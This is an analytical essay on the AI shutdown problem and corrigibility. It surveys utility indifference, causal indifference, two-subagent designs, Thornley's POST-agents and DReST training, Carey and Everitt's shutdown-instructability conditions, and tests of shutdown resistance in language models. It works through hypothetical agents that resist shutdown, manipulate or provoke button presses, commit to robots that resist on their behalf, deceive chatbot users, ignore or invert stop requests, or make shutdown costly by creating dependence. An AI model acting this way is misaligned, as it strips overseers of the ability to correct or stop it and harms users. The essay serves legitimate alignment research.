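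The agent also bets as if nobody will ever press the button. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* gives the example of a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses and destroys a million if somebody does. The bet is in a sealed container, so it can't affect whether anybody presses. The agent accepts the bet however likely a press is, because it gains a paperclip if nobody presses and the compensation makes up for the lost million if somebody does.

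### Giving the press a fixed weight

Arbital describes a simpler scheme, in which the agent gives a press a fixed weight, such as 0.25, and ignores its real probability:

0.75 × E[normal utility | act, no press] + 0.25 × E[shutdown utility | act, press]

An agent with this formula cares about what happens after a press, so it has a reason to keep its shutdown code. It gains nothing merely by making a press more or less likely, but it can gain by choosing the circumstances in which the press happens. If it buys a lottery ticket and commits itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses, the button stays unpressed only if the ticket wins. The formula gives the no-press case a weight of 0.75, so the agent acts as if it had a 75% chance of winning. It would deal with an approaching asteroid the same way, by arranging for a press if the asteroid hits.

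The trick depends on treating an unpressed button as evidence about the ticket, even though the agent hasn't made the ticket more likely to win.

### Imposing the press from outside

Causal indifference blocks the trick by replacing "given that somebody presses" with "if something outside the world set the button to pressed", which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(press). The intervention cuts the button off from its usual causes, so an imposed press is not evidence about lottery tickets or asteroids.

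Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalises a rule of this kind, which Chris Olah first suggested. Let d be the agent's policy, possibly a random one, and let B be the position of the button. The rule scores an alternative policy d′ by

v_d(d′) = Σ_B P(B | do(d)) · E[U | do(d′), do(B)]

The agent's actual policy determines how likely the human is to press the button. The agent compares other policies as though that probability would stay the same, and its own policy is acceptable if no other policy scores higher.

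For the paperclip agent, this is the same calculation as Jeffrey's test of ratifiability, and only Allow is acceptable. A designer wants the agent to choose Allow, even though that choice seemed wrong for an agent whose resistance works.

Ignoring a real influence can be expensive, though. In Taylor's main example the agent has four actions, and its utility depends on the action and the button:

| | Button not pressed | Button pressed | What actually happens |
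|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | not pressed |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | pressed |
| Make 10 clips | 10 | 0 | pressed |
| Destroy the button, make 9 clips | 9 | 0 | not pressed |

No single action is acceptable. If the agent makes 10 clips, the button is pressed, and it would have done better to shut down. If it shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and it would have done better to make clips. The only acceptable policy is to toss a fair coin between the two. The agent then calculates that either action is worth 5, but it always gets 0, because the button is pressed exactly when it makes clips. It never presses or destroys the button itself, though it would have got 5 by pressing it and 9 by destroying it.

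A comment on the post describes another difficulty. A coin lands, the agent makes a paperclip or a staple, and then somebody presses the button if the coin landed heads. A clip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and anything else is worth nothing. The agent should make clips after heads and staples after tails, for an average of 2.5. But the coin is no evidence about an *imposed* press, so the agent always makes clips, for an average of 1.5. An agent like this would also carry on as normal while people were visibly reaching for the button.

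Carey and Everitt nevertheless consider causal indifference better than utility indifference, because the agent prepares for a shutdown instruction and avoids creating helpers that would ignore one. But the agent still has no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

### Two subagents with opposite assumptions

John Wentworth and David Lorell describe an AI made up of two subagents. One has the normal goal and plans as if something outside the world will keep the button unpressed. The other has the shutdown goal and plans as if something outside the world will press the button. Both must agree on each action; otherwise, the AI takes a default action.

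Each subagent plans as if the button will turn out its way, so it agrees to give the other full control if it doesn't. The AI therefore ends up pursuing whichever goal matches the button. Until the button's state is settled, the shutdown subagent can veto a helper program that would ignore a press. Neither subagent gains by spending a clip on resistance. The one that assumes no press expects 3 clips from Allow and 2 from Resist, while the one that assumes a press can't prevent it by resisting.

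The imposed button positions are essential. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* (A.H., 2024) examines a related scheme that relies on bargaining. Wentworth replied that the scheme mainly lacked the interventions that impose these positions, which remove the incentive to manipulate the button.

Wentworth and Lorell present their design as a way to overcome one obstacle, and several problems remain. The AI has no reason to keep the humans alive or the real button within their reach, because both subagents expect the button's state to be set regardless of what the AI does. The shutdown subagent must be able to do better than the default action, or it will veto everything. It might also veto an investment whose benefits come only after a long time, depending on how its goal treats the early losses. Wentworth and Lorell are also not certain that the AI would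 never manipulate the button, since outsiders who understand how the button really works might offer the AI bets that make manipulation worthwhile.

### Preferences only between lives of equal length

Thornley's POST-agents can know exactly how resistance would change their chances of being shut down. They need no false assumption about the button, because they have no preference that would make them give anything up to change those chances.

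POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, measured in time steps before shutdown. The agent has preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour: an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. The paperclip agent, trained to satisfy POST, prefers 3 clips to 2 in a two-step life, but would choose at random between a one-step life with 1 clip and a two-step life with a million clips.

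Such an agent might seem likely to toss a coin between Allow and Resist. Thornley's argument that it won't has three steps.

Thornley first extends POST from lives to lotteries over lives. Two lotteries count as same-length if they give a positive probability to exactly the same lengths, even if the probabilities differ. Allow and Resist both leave one-step and two-step lives possible, so the agent may have a preference between them. Thornley thinks that the options in every choice a competent agent will face are same-length lotteries. If an agent gave some length probability 0 after an action, it could never revise that probability by conditionalising, and it might bet everything it had against that length for no gain.

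The second step is a principle he calls If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. If a wheel decides which flavour of free ice cream you get, and you have no preference among the flavours, you would refuse to pay a dollar to bias the wheel, even if you had to pay only when one particular flavour came up. More exactly, the principle covers lotteries X and Y with parts X₁, X₂, … and Y₁, Y₂, …, each with a probability above 0. If the agent has no preference among the parts of X, ranks each Xᵢ at least as high as Yᵢ, and prefers at least one Xᵢ to its counterpart, then it prefers X to Y.

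Together these give Neutrality, which says that, of two same-length lotteries, the agent always chooses the one that is better given some length and at least as good given every other. In a one-step life, Allow yields 1 clip and Resist yields 0. In a two-step life, Allow yields 3 and Resist yields 2. The agent therefore allows shutdown, and the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 don't affect its choice.

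The argument works for almost any goal, provided that resisting uses up something the agent could have used for its goal, which Thornley expects to be true nearly always. That matters because designers who train an agent not to resist have to define resistance, and the definition depends on what people want. For example, an agent may stay on by pleasing the user but not by manipulating them. The length of time before shutdown is much simpler to define than resistance.

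Neutrality says nothing about options that are better at one length and worse at another. Suppose one action yields 1 clip whether the agent's life is short or long, and an investment yields 0 in a short life and 3 in a long one. To settle such cases, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. The agent maximises

Σᵢ uᵢ(Xᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the lottery given length i and uᵢ is the agent's utility function for lives of that length. The investment scores 0 + 3 = 3 and the other action 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

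The sum makes sense only if utilities in lives of different lengths share a scale. Thornley sets this scale with a method from the philosopher Frank Ramsey that compares two lotteries. One gives an even chance of a short life with 1 clip or a long life with none, and the other swaps which life has the clip. Training the agent to be exactly indifferent between the lotteries makes a clip count equally in both lives.

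The rest of the derivation uses transitivity and a weak form of independence. Since the agent is indifferent to moving utility from one length to another on this scale, the investment's 0 and 3 can become 1.2 and 1.8. That beats 1 and 1 at both lengths, and Neutrality does the rest. (The full proof first lowers the total slightly, so that Neutrality applies at that end as well.)

Designers can give different lengths of life different weights. If they train the agent to treat 1 clip in a short life like 9 in a long one, then Allow, Hurry and Resist have weighted scores of 1.2, 2 and 0.2. The agent hurries, as it should if it will probably stop early. The chance-state model gives the same scores when p = 0.9, and in general Neutrality+ uses the same formula as that model. But in Neutrality+, p is a weight that designers train into the agent rather than the agent's belief about how likely the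 press is.

Incomplete preferences matter mostly in training. Neutrality+ ranks any two same-length lotteries, so if Thornley is right about the choices agents face in deployment, the agent's preferences among its real options are complete. He also considers the worry that a series of trades could lead an agent with incomplete preferences to pay for something it could have had for free, and that the agent might complete its preferences to protect itself. He answers that it can instead make a plan and stick to it.

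### When a neutral agent still interferes

A neutral agent may resist shutdown if still running after resisting would be a sign of something useful. Suppose an agent that resists and keeps running can infer that it is powerful, and so expects 10 clips in the second step instead of 2. Resisting then yields 0 clips in a short life and 10 in a long one, while allowing shutdown yields 1 and 3. With equal weights, resisting scores 10 and allowing scores 4, so the agent resists.

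Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be stronger evidence of power. If a feeble attempt yields 0 and 11, the agent prefers it to a serious one, even though the feeble attempt raises the chance of a second step only from 0.1 to 0.1001. A neutral agent might also resist shutdown by accident, for instance by building its factory on top of the button because the site is convenient. Several independent off switches would deal with that problem.

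The lottery-ticket trick also appears here, in a form that Soares and colleagues called managing the news. Suppose the agent makes 2 clips in two steps and then gets either bad or good news, with equal probability. After bad news, it runs for a third step but makes nothing more. After good news, it would make 3 more clips in a third step, but it will probably stop first, so its overall chance of making them is 0.1. When the agent does reach a third step, it therefore makes an average of (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5)/0.6 = 2.5 clips in total.

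Suppose the agent can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown on its behalf, but only after good news. If this raises the chance of getting the extra clips to 0.4, the average for lives with a third step becomes (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5)/0.9, or about 3.33. The shorter lives yield 2 either way. A neutral agent therefore prefers to build the robot if doing so requires no resources.

After the news arrives, the agent would no longer give up any clips to resist, so the trick needs a binding commitment. Thornley expects such commitments to use up resources. With equal weights, the agent doesn't build the robot if doing so uses up more than about 0.42 clips. This gives some protection, but less than there is against direct resistance, which the agent avoids if it would use up any clips at all.

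Neutral agents violate independence as well as completeness. Suppose X yields 1 clip in a short life (probability 0.8) and 6 in a long one (0.2), while Y yields 1 in a short life (0.2) and 5 in a long one (0.8). The agent prefers X, which yields as much as Y in a short life and more in a long one. If each is then mixed half and half with a long life of 1 clip, the average for long lives becomes about 1.83 for X and 2.78 for Y, so the agent prefers the mixture with Y, even though the same option was added to both.

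### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce the wrong behaviour for POST. In a Markov decision process where the agent can always observe its state, some best policy always picks the same action in the same state, so a fully trained agent may never choose at random. Thornley's training method gives the agent less reward for repeating a trajectory length it has already chosen, and hides its earlier choices from it. He calls the reward scheme DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories).

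In a simplified version, an agent goes through a maze twice, choosing a short or long run each time, with no memory of the first run when it starts the second. It earns 1 for doing as well as possible in a run of the length it chose, but only 0.5 if the second run is the same length as the first. An agent that always picks the long run earns 1.5 in total. One that picks each length with probability 0.5 repeats itself half the time and earns 1.75 on average. Alternating would earn 2, but the agent can't do that reliably without remembering its first choice.

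Thornley and co-authors tested the method on simple reinforcement-learning agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), and Thornley reports that it worked well. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) then used it to train deep reinforcement-learning agents, in experiments that Thorstad describes. These agents move around a small grid with walls and collect coins by stepping on them. Stepping on a button delays the end of the game. Two scores measure the results.

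- Neutrality: −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if each is equally likely, about 0.47 if the split is 90 to 10, and 0 if the agent always picks the same one.
- Usefulness: the coins that the agent collects in a run of each length, as a share of the most it could expect to collect in that time, averaged over the lengths that it chooses.

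Cullen and colleagues found near-optimal scores on both measures, so the reward scheme can produce agents that vary the length of their runs and still work efficiently within each run.

The neutrality score differs from the condition that Thornley calls Neutrality. An agent with a perfect score steps on the delay button half the time, so it resists shutdown half the time if delaying the end counts as resistance. Thornley argues that the same agent will reliably allow shutdown once every length of life is possible after every action. For that, the agent must extend its lack of preference from lives to lotteries, and refuse to give anything up to shift probability between lengths. A high score for random choice is not direct evidence of either. Thornley expects ordinary training for competence to produce both, since an agent that bribed a barista to hand it one of two identical coffees would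 waste its user's money.

### The price in bets

Utility indifference led to absurd bets, and fixed weights led to tricks with lottery tickets. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that some such cost is unavoidable. It considers two conditions on an agent with utility function U and an event that the agent is supposed not to care about:

- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
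- Weak indifference: if one action has a higher expected utility than another given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers it.

The second is close to Neutrality. It stops the agent from paying to change the event's probability.

In the proof, Northland and Southland are at war, and one of them will win. The agent sends a courier to one of the countries with a bet on either one to win. The courier tends to persuade his hosts to surrender, so the country he visits will probably lose. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting. In the table, the first letter of each action is the courier's destination and the second is the country the agent bets on.

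| Action | Chance that Northland wins | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NS | 10% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SN | 90% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| SS | 90% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

If the courier goes to Northland, Southland will probably win, so sane betting requires the agent to prefer NS to NN. But SS pays 0.1 more than NS whoever wins, so weak indifference requires it to prefer SS to NS. By the same reasoning, sane betting requires it to prefer SN to SS, and weak indifference requires it to prefer NN to SN. These preferences form a circle, with NS above NN, NN above SN, SN above SS, and SS above NS. A similar problem exists for any utility function that doesn't value all outcomes equally.

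In the shutdown case, a Northland victory corresponds to the button not being pressed. Sending the courier north corresponds to behaving in a way that alarms people, and backing Northland corresponds to starting a project that pays off only if the agent keeps running for a long time. An agent that expects its alarming behaviour to get it switched off should avoid long projects, but an agent that ignores its influence on whether the button is pressed can't always do so.

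An ordinary expected-utility maximiser does not satisfy weak indifference. It picks NS or SN, accepting a loss of 0.1 so that the war turns out as it prefers. The four designs are meant to prevent this, so they have to give up something else.

An agent with utility indifference doesn't make sane bets at all. It looks only at the column for no press, so it chooses NN, which is actually worth 0.1. The two subagents do little better. Whichever country each one assumes will win, both prefer NN to SN and SS to NS, so they can only bargain over NN and SS, which have poor expected payoffs. They also treat the button's position as unrelated to whether a human is reaching for it, so an outsider who knew the two were related could win money from them.

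An agent that follows Neutrality+ also misses some sensible bets. If w is the weight on a Northland victory, NN is worth w and NS is worth 0.9 − w, so the agent bets sensibly on a northern trip only if w is below 0.45, and sensibly on a southern trip only if w is above 0.55. No weight works for both, but designers can limit these losses by matching the weights to the usual chance of a press, which will handle most bets. Suppose the paperclip agent is offered a bet that wins 2 clips if it stops late and loses 1 if it stops early, and an early stop has probability 0.9. With equal weights it accepts, and loses 0.7 clips on average. With weights of 0.9 on stopping early and 0.1 on stopping late, it declines. The agent bets badly when its own behaviour, or anything else, moves the real probability away from the weights.

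Taylor's rule behaves differently because it uses the actual probability of a press under the agent's current policy. When the agent chooses between two actions, the rule satisfies both conditions, so its choices form a complete cycle rather than a consistent ranking. When all four actions are available, the agent picks NN or SS with equal probability, for an expected payoff of 0.1.

### The tax-dodger

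Thorstad thinks POST-agents reason like someone with a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, and in both cases you'll be better off having kept your money, so you shouldn't pay. This leaves out the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. In the same way, he says, an agent that does as well as possible for each length of life ignores its power to live longer and collect more.

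Thornley had already considered Joyce's version of this objection, which involves paying to protect a windshield. He answers that dominance reasoning goes wrong there because you prefer paying and having an intact windshield to not paying and having a smashed one. A POST-agent, however, doesn't prefer a two-step life with 2 clips to a one-step life with 1, so when resisting makes the longer life more likely, the agent gets nothing it wants in return for the lost clip. The tax-dodger does prefer paying and staying free to keeping the money and going to jail, so his argument fails by his own standards.

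As a defence against the charge of irrationality, I think this succeeds for Allow and Resist.

 The agent isn't overlooking its influence on the button. It has no use for it.

The answer doesn't cover the bets. An agent can lack any preference about when it stops and still want more clips however long it runs. If a bet gives it 2 clips in the unlikely case, takes away 1 in the likely one, and changes neither probability, the natural advice is to decline. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, the agent accepts. Its lack of preference between lengths doesn't explain why the probabilities shouldn't count here. The better defence is that some inconsistency or bad betting is a known consequence of building an agent that won't give anything up to influence its own shutdown. Thornley could accept that, since constructive decision theory doesn't treat breaking an axiom as a defect in itself.

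Thorstad also argues that neutral agents are less useful, whether or not they are irrational. Suppose an agent in a grid can collect 1 coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent steps on the delay button and collects 100. An agent that chooses the length at random averages 50.5, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score because each run is compared only with the best possible run of the same length. The loss grows without limit as the number of coins available in the longer run increases. Thorstad calls this a safety tax, and notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

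In use, the loss could be even larger, because a neutral agent won't sacrifice anything for a longer run. In one of Thornley's own examples, an agent whose goal is to increase its user's bank balance can work, which brings in $1, or steal, which brings in $2. It makes another $100 if it is still running at the next step, which has probability 0.99 if it works and 0.01 if it steals. Working is worth $100 on average and stealing $3, but the neutral agent steals because stealing brings in a dollar more whether or not it keeps running.

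Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but replies that the agent will let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to count theft as a loss. In his example, retraining lowers the value of stealing at the first step from 2 to 0, so the agent works instead. He also shows that the recklessness doesn't extend to every danger. The length of the agent's life depends on when it receives a shutdown signal, so a robot wrecked by a car may still have a long life in this sense but achieve nothing in it. A neutral robot will therefore wait for a gap in the traffic.

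Part of the loss comes from the safety that designers asked for. The paperclip agent expects 1.2 clips instead of 1.8 because it doesn't resist shutdown, and nobody should want the 0.6 it would gain by resisting. The theft is different because the user also wanted the agent to keep running. Neutrality removes the incentive to stay on by doing good work along with the incentive to stay on by force. Retraining can restore particular reasons for good behaviour, such as an aversion to stealing, but only after someone notices that they are missing. That delay is tolerable when the agent steals a dollar, but much worse if its first reckless act does irreversible harm.

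## Deception, dependence and disobedience in one worked case

The paperclip agent can interfere only before the human decides. Carey and Everitt study a chatbot that can also interfere afterwards. It is highly capable and trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot can shape the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop. If the user asks anyway, it can carry on, for instance by opening a new chat window.

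### From the first decision to the user's utility

Carey and Everitt define a shutdown problem as a chain of causes:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

- D₁ is the agent's first decision.
- H is the human's request. It is 0 if the human asks the agent to shut down and 1 otherwise.
- D₂ is the agent's second decision, about whether to comply.
- S is 0 if the agent and any subagents have shut down, and 1 if not.
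- U is the human's utility, not the agent's.

The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user (M = 1) or not (M = 0), and later whether to continue (O = 1) or stop (O = 0). The conversation is equally likely to be good for the user (L = 1) or bad (L = 0). Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the equations:

H = M ⊕ L

S = O

U = S(2L − 1)

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", so H is 1 when exactly one of M and L is 1. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate anyone, users ask it to stop exactly when the conversation is bad for them. If it does manipulate them, those users let it continue and the others ask it to stop. Continuing is worth 1 or −1 to the user, and stopping is worth 0.

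Carey and Everitt model the user's request with an equation, as they might model rainfall, rather than as a choice the user makes to maximise something. They do this because they are analysing the agent's decision, and because an equation can describe any human behaviour. The off-switch game covered only rational and noisily rational people, whereas the users in this case ask for the opposite of what is good for them whenever the chatbot manipulates them.

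Carey and Everitt also separate the request from the shutdown. An agent may decide to comply and still fail to shut down because it has already launched subagents that ignore commands. Or the request may cut the power directly, whatever the agent decides. In these equations the chatbot controls S, so it can keep every conversation going by ignoring requests and has no need to manipulate anyone. If a request cut the power, manipulation would be its only way to keep an unhappy user talking.

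### Three conditions for control

Write U_off for the utility that the human would get if the agent shut down. Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If something outside the model imposed a request to shut down, the agent would certainly shut down.
- Vigilance: if E[U | what the human observes] < E[U_off | what the human observes], then H = 0. The human asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they expect to do worse by letting the agent continue. The agent must ensure that this holds with probability 1.
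- Caution: E[U_off] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down doesn't leave the human below a neutral level of 0 on average.

An agent that meets all three conditions never gives the human negative expected utility. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop and an obedient agent does, so the human gets U_off. Otherwise, the human's expected utility is at least as high as from stopping. E[U] is therefore at least E[U_off], which is at least 0 if the agent is cautious.

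### Two policies with the same results

Carey and Everitt compare a chatbot that respects the user and obeys (M = 0, O = H) with one that manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what they ask (M = 1, O = 1 − H). The table adds a chatbot that manipulates the user and obeys.

| | Conversation is bad for the user | Conversation is good for the user | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | user asks, chatbot stops: 0 | user doesn't ask, chatbot continues: 1 | 0.5 |
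| Manipulate and invert | user doesn't ask, chatbot stops: 0 | user asks, chatbot continues: 1 | 0.5 |
| Manipulate and obey | user doesn't ask, chatbot continues: −1 | user asks, chatbot stops: 0 | −0.5 |

The chatbots in the first two rows stop for the same users. But only the one that respects and obeys is under the users' control, because it would also stop if one of the other users asked it to. The chatbot that inverts requests would continue, so it fails the obedience condition. It meets the vigilance condition, because it is about to do what is best for each user whatever they ask. Vigilance rules out the chatbot in the last row, which obeys every request but has talked the unhappy users out of asking it to stop.

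Carey and Everitt test for control by asking whether the agent would still obey if people changed their minds. In one of their examples, users come to care only about being obeyed. If obedience is worth 1 to them and disobedience −1, the chatbot that respects and obeys gives them 1, and the one that inverts requests gives them −1. Shutting down at once would average 0, because half of the manipulated users ask for that. Carey and Everitt, following a suggestion by Alexander Turner, call a policy non-obstructive if people do at least as well with it as with an immediate shutdown, even after such a change. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive for every change that doesn't itself make the human less vigilant.

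The inverting chatbot also needs an exact model of how its manipulation works. If manipulation reverses only 80% of requests, the user's expected utility falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and users cannot correct the mistakes.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that neither control nor benefit guarantees the other. For example, the inverting chatbot benefits people without giving them control, while an obedient chatbot can harm a user who never thinks to ask it to stop.

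### Making shutdown costly

The caution condition deals with dependence. Suppose from here on that the conversation is bad for nine users in ten. A chatbot that respects and obeys then gives users an expected utility of 0.1. Now suppose that the chatbot becomes the only place where users keep their passwords and appointments, so that they lose 3 by shutting it down. A user who dislikes the conversation loses only 1 by continuing, so they don't ask it to stop.

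The chatbot would obey if asked to shut down, and the user is choosing the better of two bad outcomes, but the expected utility is now 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8. The chatbot fails only the caution condition, because E[U_off], the expected utility if it is shut down, is −3. It is still non-obstructive, because −0.8 is better than −3.

The three conditions don't rule out every kind of manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. The human benefits overall, so vigilance doesn't require a request to shut down. The conditions also let an agent provoke shutdown requests. If the chatbot is so irritating that every user asks it to stop, and it stops, it is obedient and cautious, and its users still count as vigilant because vigilance allows unnecessary requests. Thornley's requirements forbid this because the agent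 has caused the button press.

The conditions concern what the agent does, so developers don't need to know its goals to test them. But vigilance and caution depend on the human's utility function. Carey and Everitt admit that designers who had this function could instead build an agent to maximise it. They therefore suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans and to prefer reversible actions.

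### The same chatbot in the three models

Suppose now that the chatbot gets 1 unit of utility if the conversation continues and 0 if it ends. If the chatbot obeys requests, it gets an average of 0.1 without manipulation and 0.9 with manipulation. The table shows which kinds of interference each model can represent.

| | Chance state with fixed probability | Game | Shutdown in the chatbot's utility |
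|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the request | no | yes, as a move | yes, as a lower chance of a request |
| Misleading the user | no | yes, if the user lacks information | only as a lower chance of a request |
| Making shutdown costly to the user | no | yes, through the user's payoffs | only as a lower chance of a request |
| Provoking a request | no | yes, as a move | yes, as a higher chance of a request |
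| Ignoring a request | yes, if the state is the request | yes, if the chatbot moves again | yes |

In the chance-state model, the probability of a shutdown request is 0.9 whatever the chatbot does, so it gains nothing by flattering users, hiding the stop button or irritating people. A modeller could include the harm of losing one's passwords in the result, but not its effect on whether the user requests a shutdown. The model can represent disobedience, because obeying requests is worth 0.1 to the chatbot and ignoring them is worth 1. If the modeller instead makes the shutdown itself the state, the incentive to disobey also disappears, because there is no request to ignore.

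A request with a fixed probability also gives the agent no information about whether the conversation is good for the user. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, limits its argument to cases like this, in which the agent regards its goal as settled and human intervention as outside interference with no corrective value.

These gaps arise because the probability is fixed, not because the human is a chance variable. Carey and Everitt's H is also a chance variable, but it depends on D₁. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analyses a related model in which a human can override an agent's actions. The override is a chance variable, but the agent would generally do worse if it ignored how overrides worked.

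The agent in the off-switch game is uncertain about what the human wants, but a game model doesn't require this. *The Oversight Game* (2025), for instance, leaves out that uncertainty to study when to apply limited human oversight. The chatbot can block a shutdown request by removing the user's means of making it, or deter one by giving the user more to lose from shutdown. It can also provoke a request, though a chatbot whose only goal is to keep talking gains nothing from that.

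Whether the chatbot can mislead users depends on what they know. Suppose it obeys requests to stop, and users can't tell whether the conversation is good for them and rely on its account. If it tells the truth, it keeps the one user in ten for whom the conversation is good. If it always says that the conversation is good, users who trust it all stay, and it gets 1. Users who know that it always says this learn nothing from it. They expect −0.8 from continuing, so they all ask it to stop, and it gets 0. But the chatbot can gain a little even from users who know its policy if it lies to slightly fewer than one in nine of those for whom the conversation is bad. Slightly more than half of the users who are told that the conversation is good are then hearing the truth, so they do better by staying, and the chatbot gets almost 0.2.

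The game can represent a chatbot ignoring a request only if the chatbot has a move after the user's. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* restates Carey and Everitt's conditions for a version of the off-switch game that has no such move. It counts the assistant as shut down whenever the assistant waits and the human tells it to turn off, so every assistant that waits is obedient by definition.

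Suppose the chatbot's own utility includes a value k for stopping when asked. The chatbot ignores a request if carrying on afterwards is worth more than k. Otherwise it obeys and, like the paperclip agent, gains by blocking requests if k is low (here, below 1) and by provoking them if k is high.

As in the model of Soares and colleagues, deception and good work can be worth the same to the agent. Manipulation cuts the chance of a request from 0.9 to 0.1, and so would improving the conversation until it was good for nine users in ten. Both give the chatbot the same lottery, worth 0.9 + 0.1k. For the users, manipulation by an obedient chatbot is worth −0.9 on average, and the improvement is worth 0.9. A penalty for lying would make manipulation worth less to the chatbot than the improvement.

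### Whether the user is a player

Kenton and colleagues propose a test that could settle whether to model the user as a player. They count something as an agent if it would act differently after learning that its actions had different effects. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right counts as an agent because it will go left if it learns the cheese has moved there. A rock blocking a pipe won't change if the pipe gets wider.

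To apply the test to the chatbot's users, suppose its developers change the stop button so that it starts a new conversation, and tell everyone that closing the window now ends the chat. Users who switch to closing the window are adapting to the effects of their actions, so they belong in the model as players. Kenton and colleagues add a check for whether a choice responds to its effects. If the button did nothing, a person using it for a purpose would have no reason to press it more often when the conversation got worse, so someone who did so out of irritation would be reacting rather than deciding.

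The users in Carey's equations fail the test because H depends only on M and L, so they make the same requests whether the chatbot obeys or inverts them. Real users who knew about the inversion would probably start asking for the opposite of what they wanted.

But the test assumes that people learn about the change. A user might adapt well once informed and still fall for a chatbot whose policy nobody has explained. Kenton and colleagues say that humans can be almost perfect agents in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others. If users pass the test, a modeller has reason to treat them as players, but not to assume that they know the chatbot's policy. Assuming that they know it lowers the payoff of the chatbot that always gives good news from 1 to 0.

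The answer can also depend on how much of the system the modeller considers. A thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it. Similarly, an operator who must press a button whenever a red light comes on may not adapt to anything, but the managers who wrote the rule would. A model of one afternoon could treat the operator as a chance variable, but a model of several years should probably include the managers as players.

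Carey explains that if part of the environment, here the human, is modelled as another player and both sides play a Nash equilibrium, the equilibrium limits how the human can behave. The modeller may then be able to rule out some incentives that a single-agent model leaves open. But if the human observes the agent's policy and responds to it, the agent also has a way to influence the human that the original causal diagram doesn't show. For example, a chatbot known to delete people's records when they leave could deter requests before it had deleted anything.

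Diagrams can hide influence for another reason. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed that a content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users' original opinions. In their diagram, the recommender had no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers usually build such models from past clicks, which reflect how people reacted to recommended content. If people had reacted differently, the predictions and recommendations would also be different. The recommender may therefore be adapting to its influence on users, even though the diagram shows no incentive to influence them.

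The procedure that Kenton and colleagues use to identify agents has trouble with the off-switch game and similar games, because it assigns all decisions to a single agent when a human and a robot share the same utility. Its results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out a decision, the procedure can label that decision's effects as decisions. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on the choice of causal variables.

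### Tests on language models

In tests from 2025 and 2026, clearer requests generally made language models more likely to accept a shutdown they had been told was coming. These tests include those in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026).

Each model of the shutdown decision is consistent with that result. A clearer request may change the language model's estimate of what the user wants, as in a game, or make stopping count as success, as in a consequence model. It may also lead the language model to treat the request as genuine. Google DeepMind concludes that its test environment has too many confounders to provide compelling evidence of self-preservation. Biyani and colleagues note that a language model's stated reason doesn't establish its underlying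 motivation.

Biyani and colleagues insert their requests into recorded conversations, so the language model cannot affect whether a request arrives. This makes the request a chance state by design and is close to the do(H = 0) in Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience. Such a test can show whether a language model ignores a request, but not whether it would have misled the user or made its own shutdown harmful.
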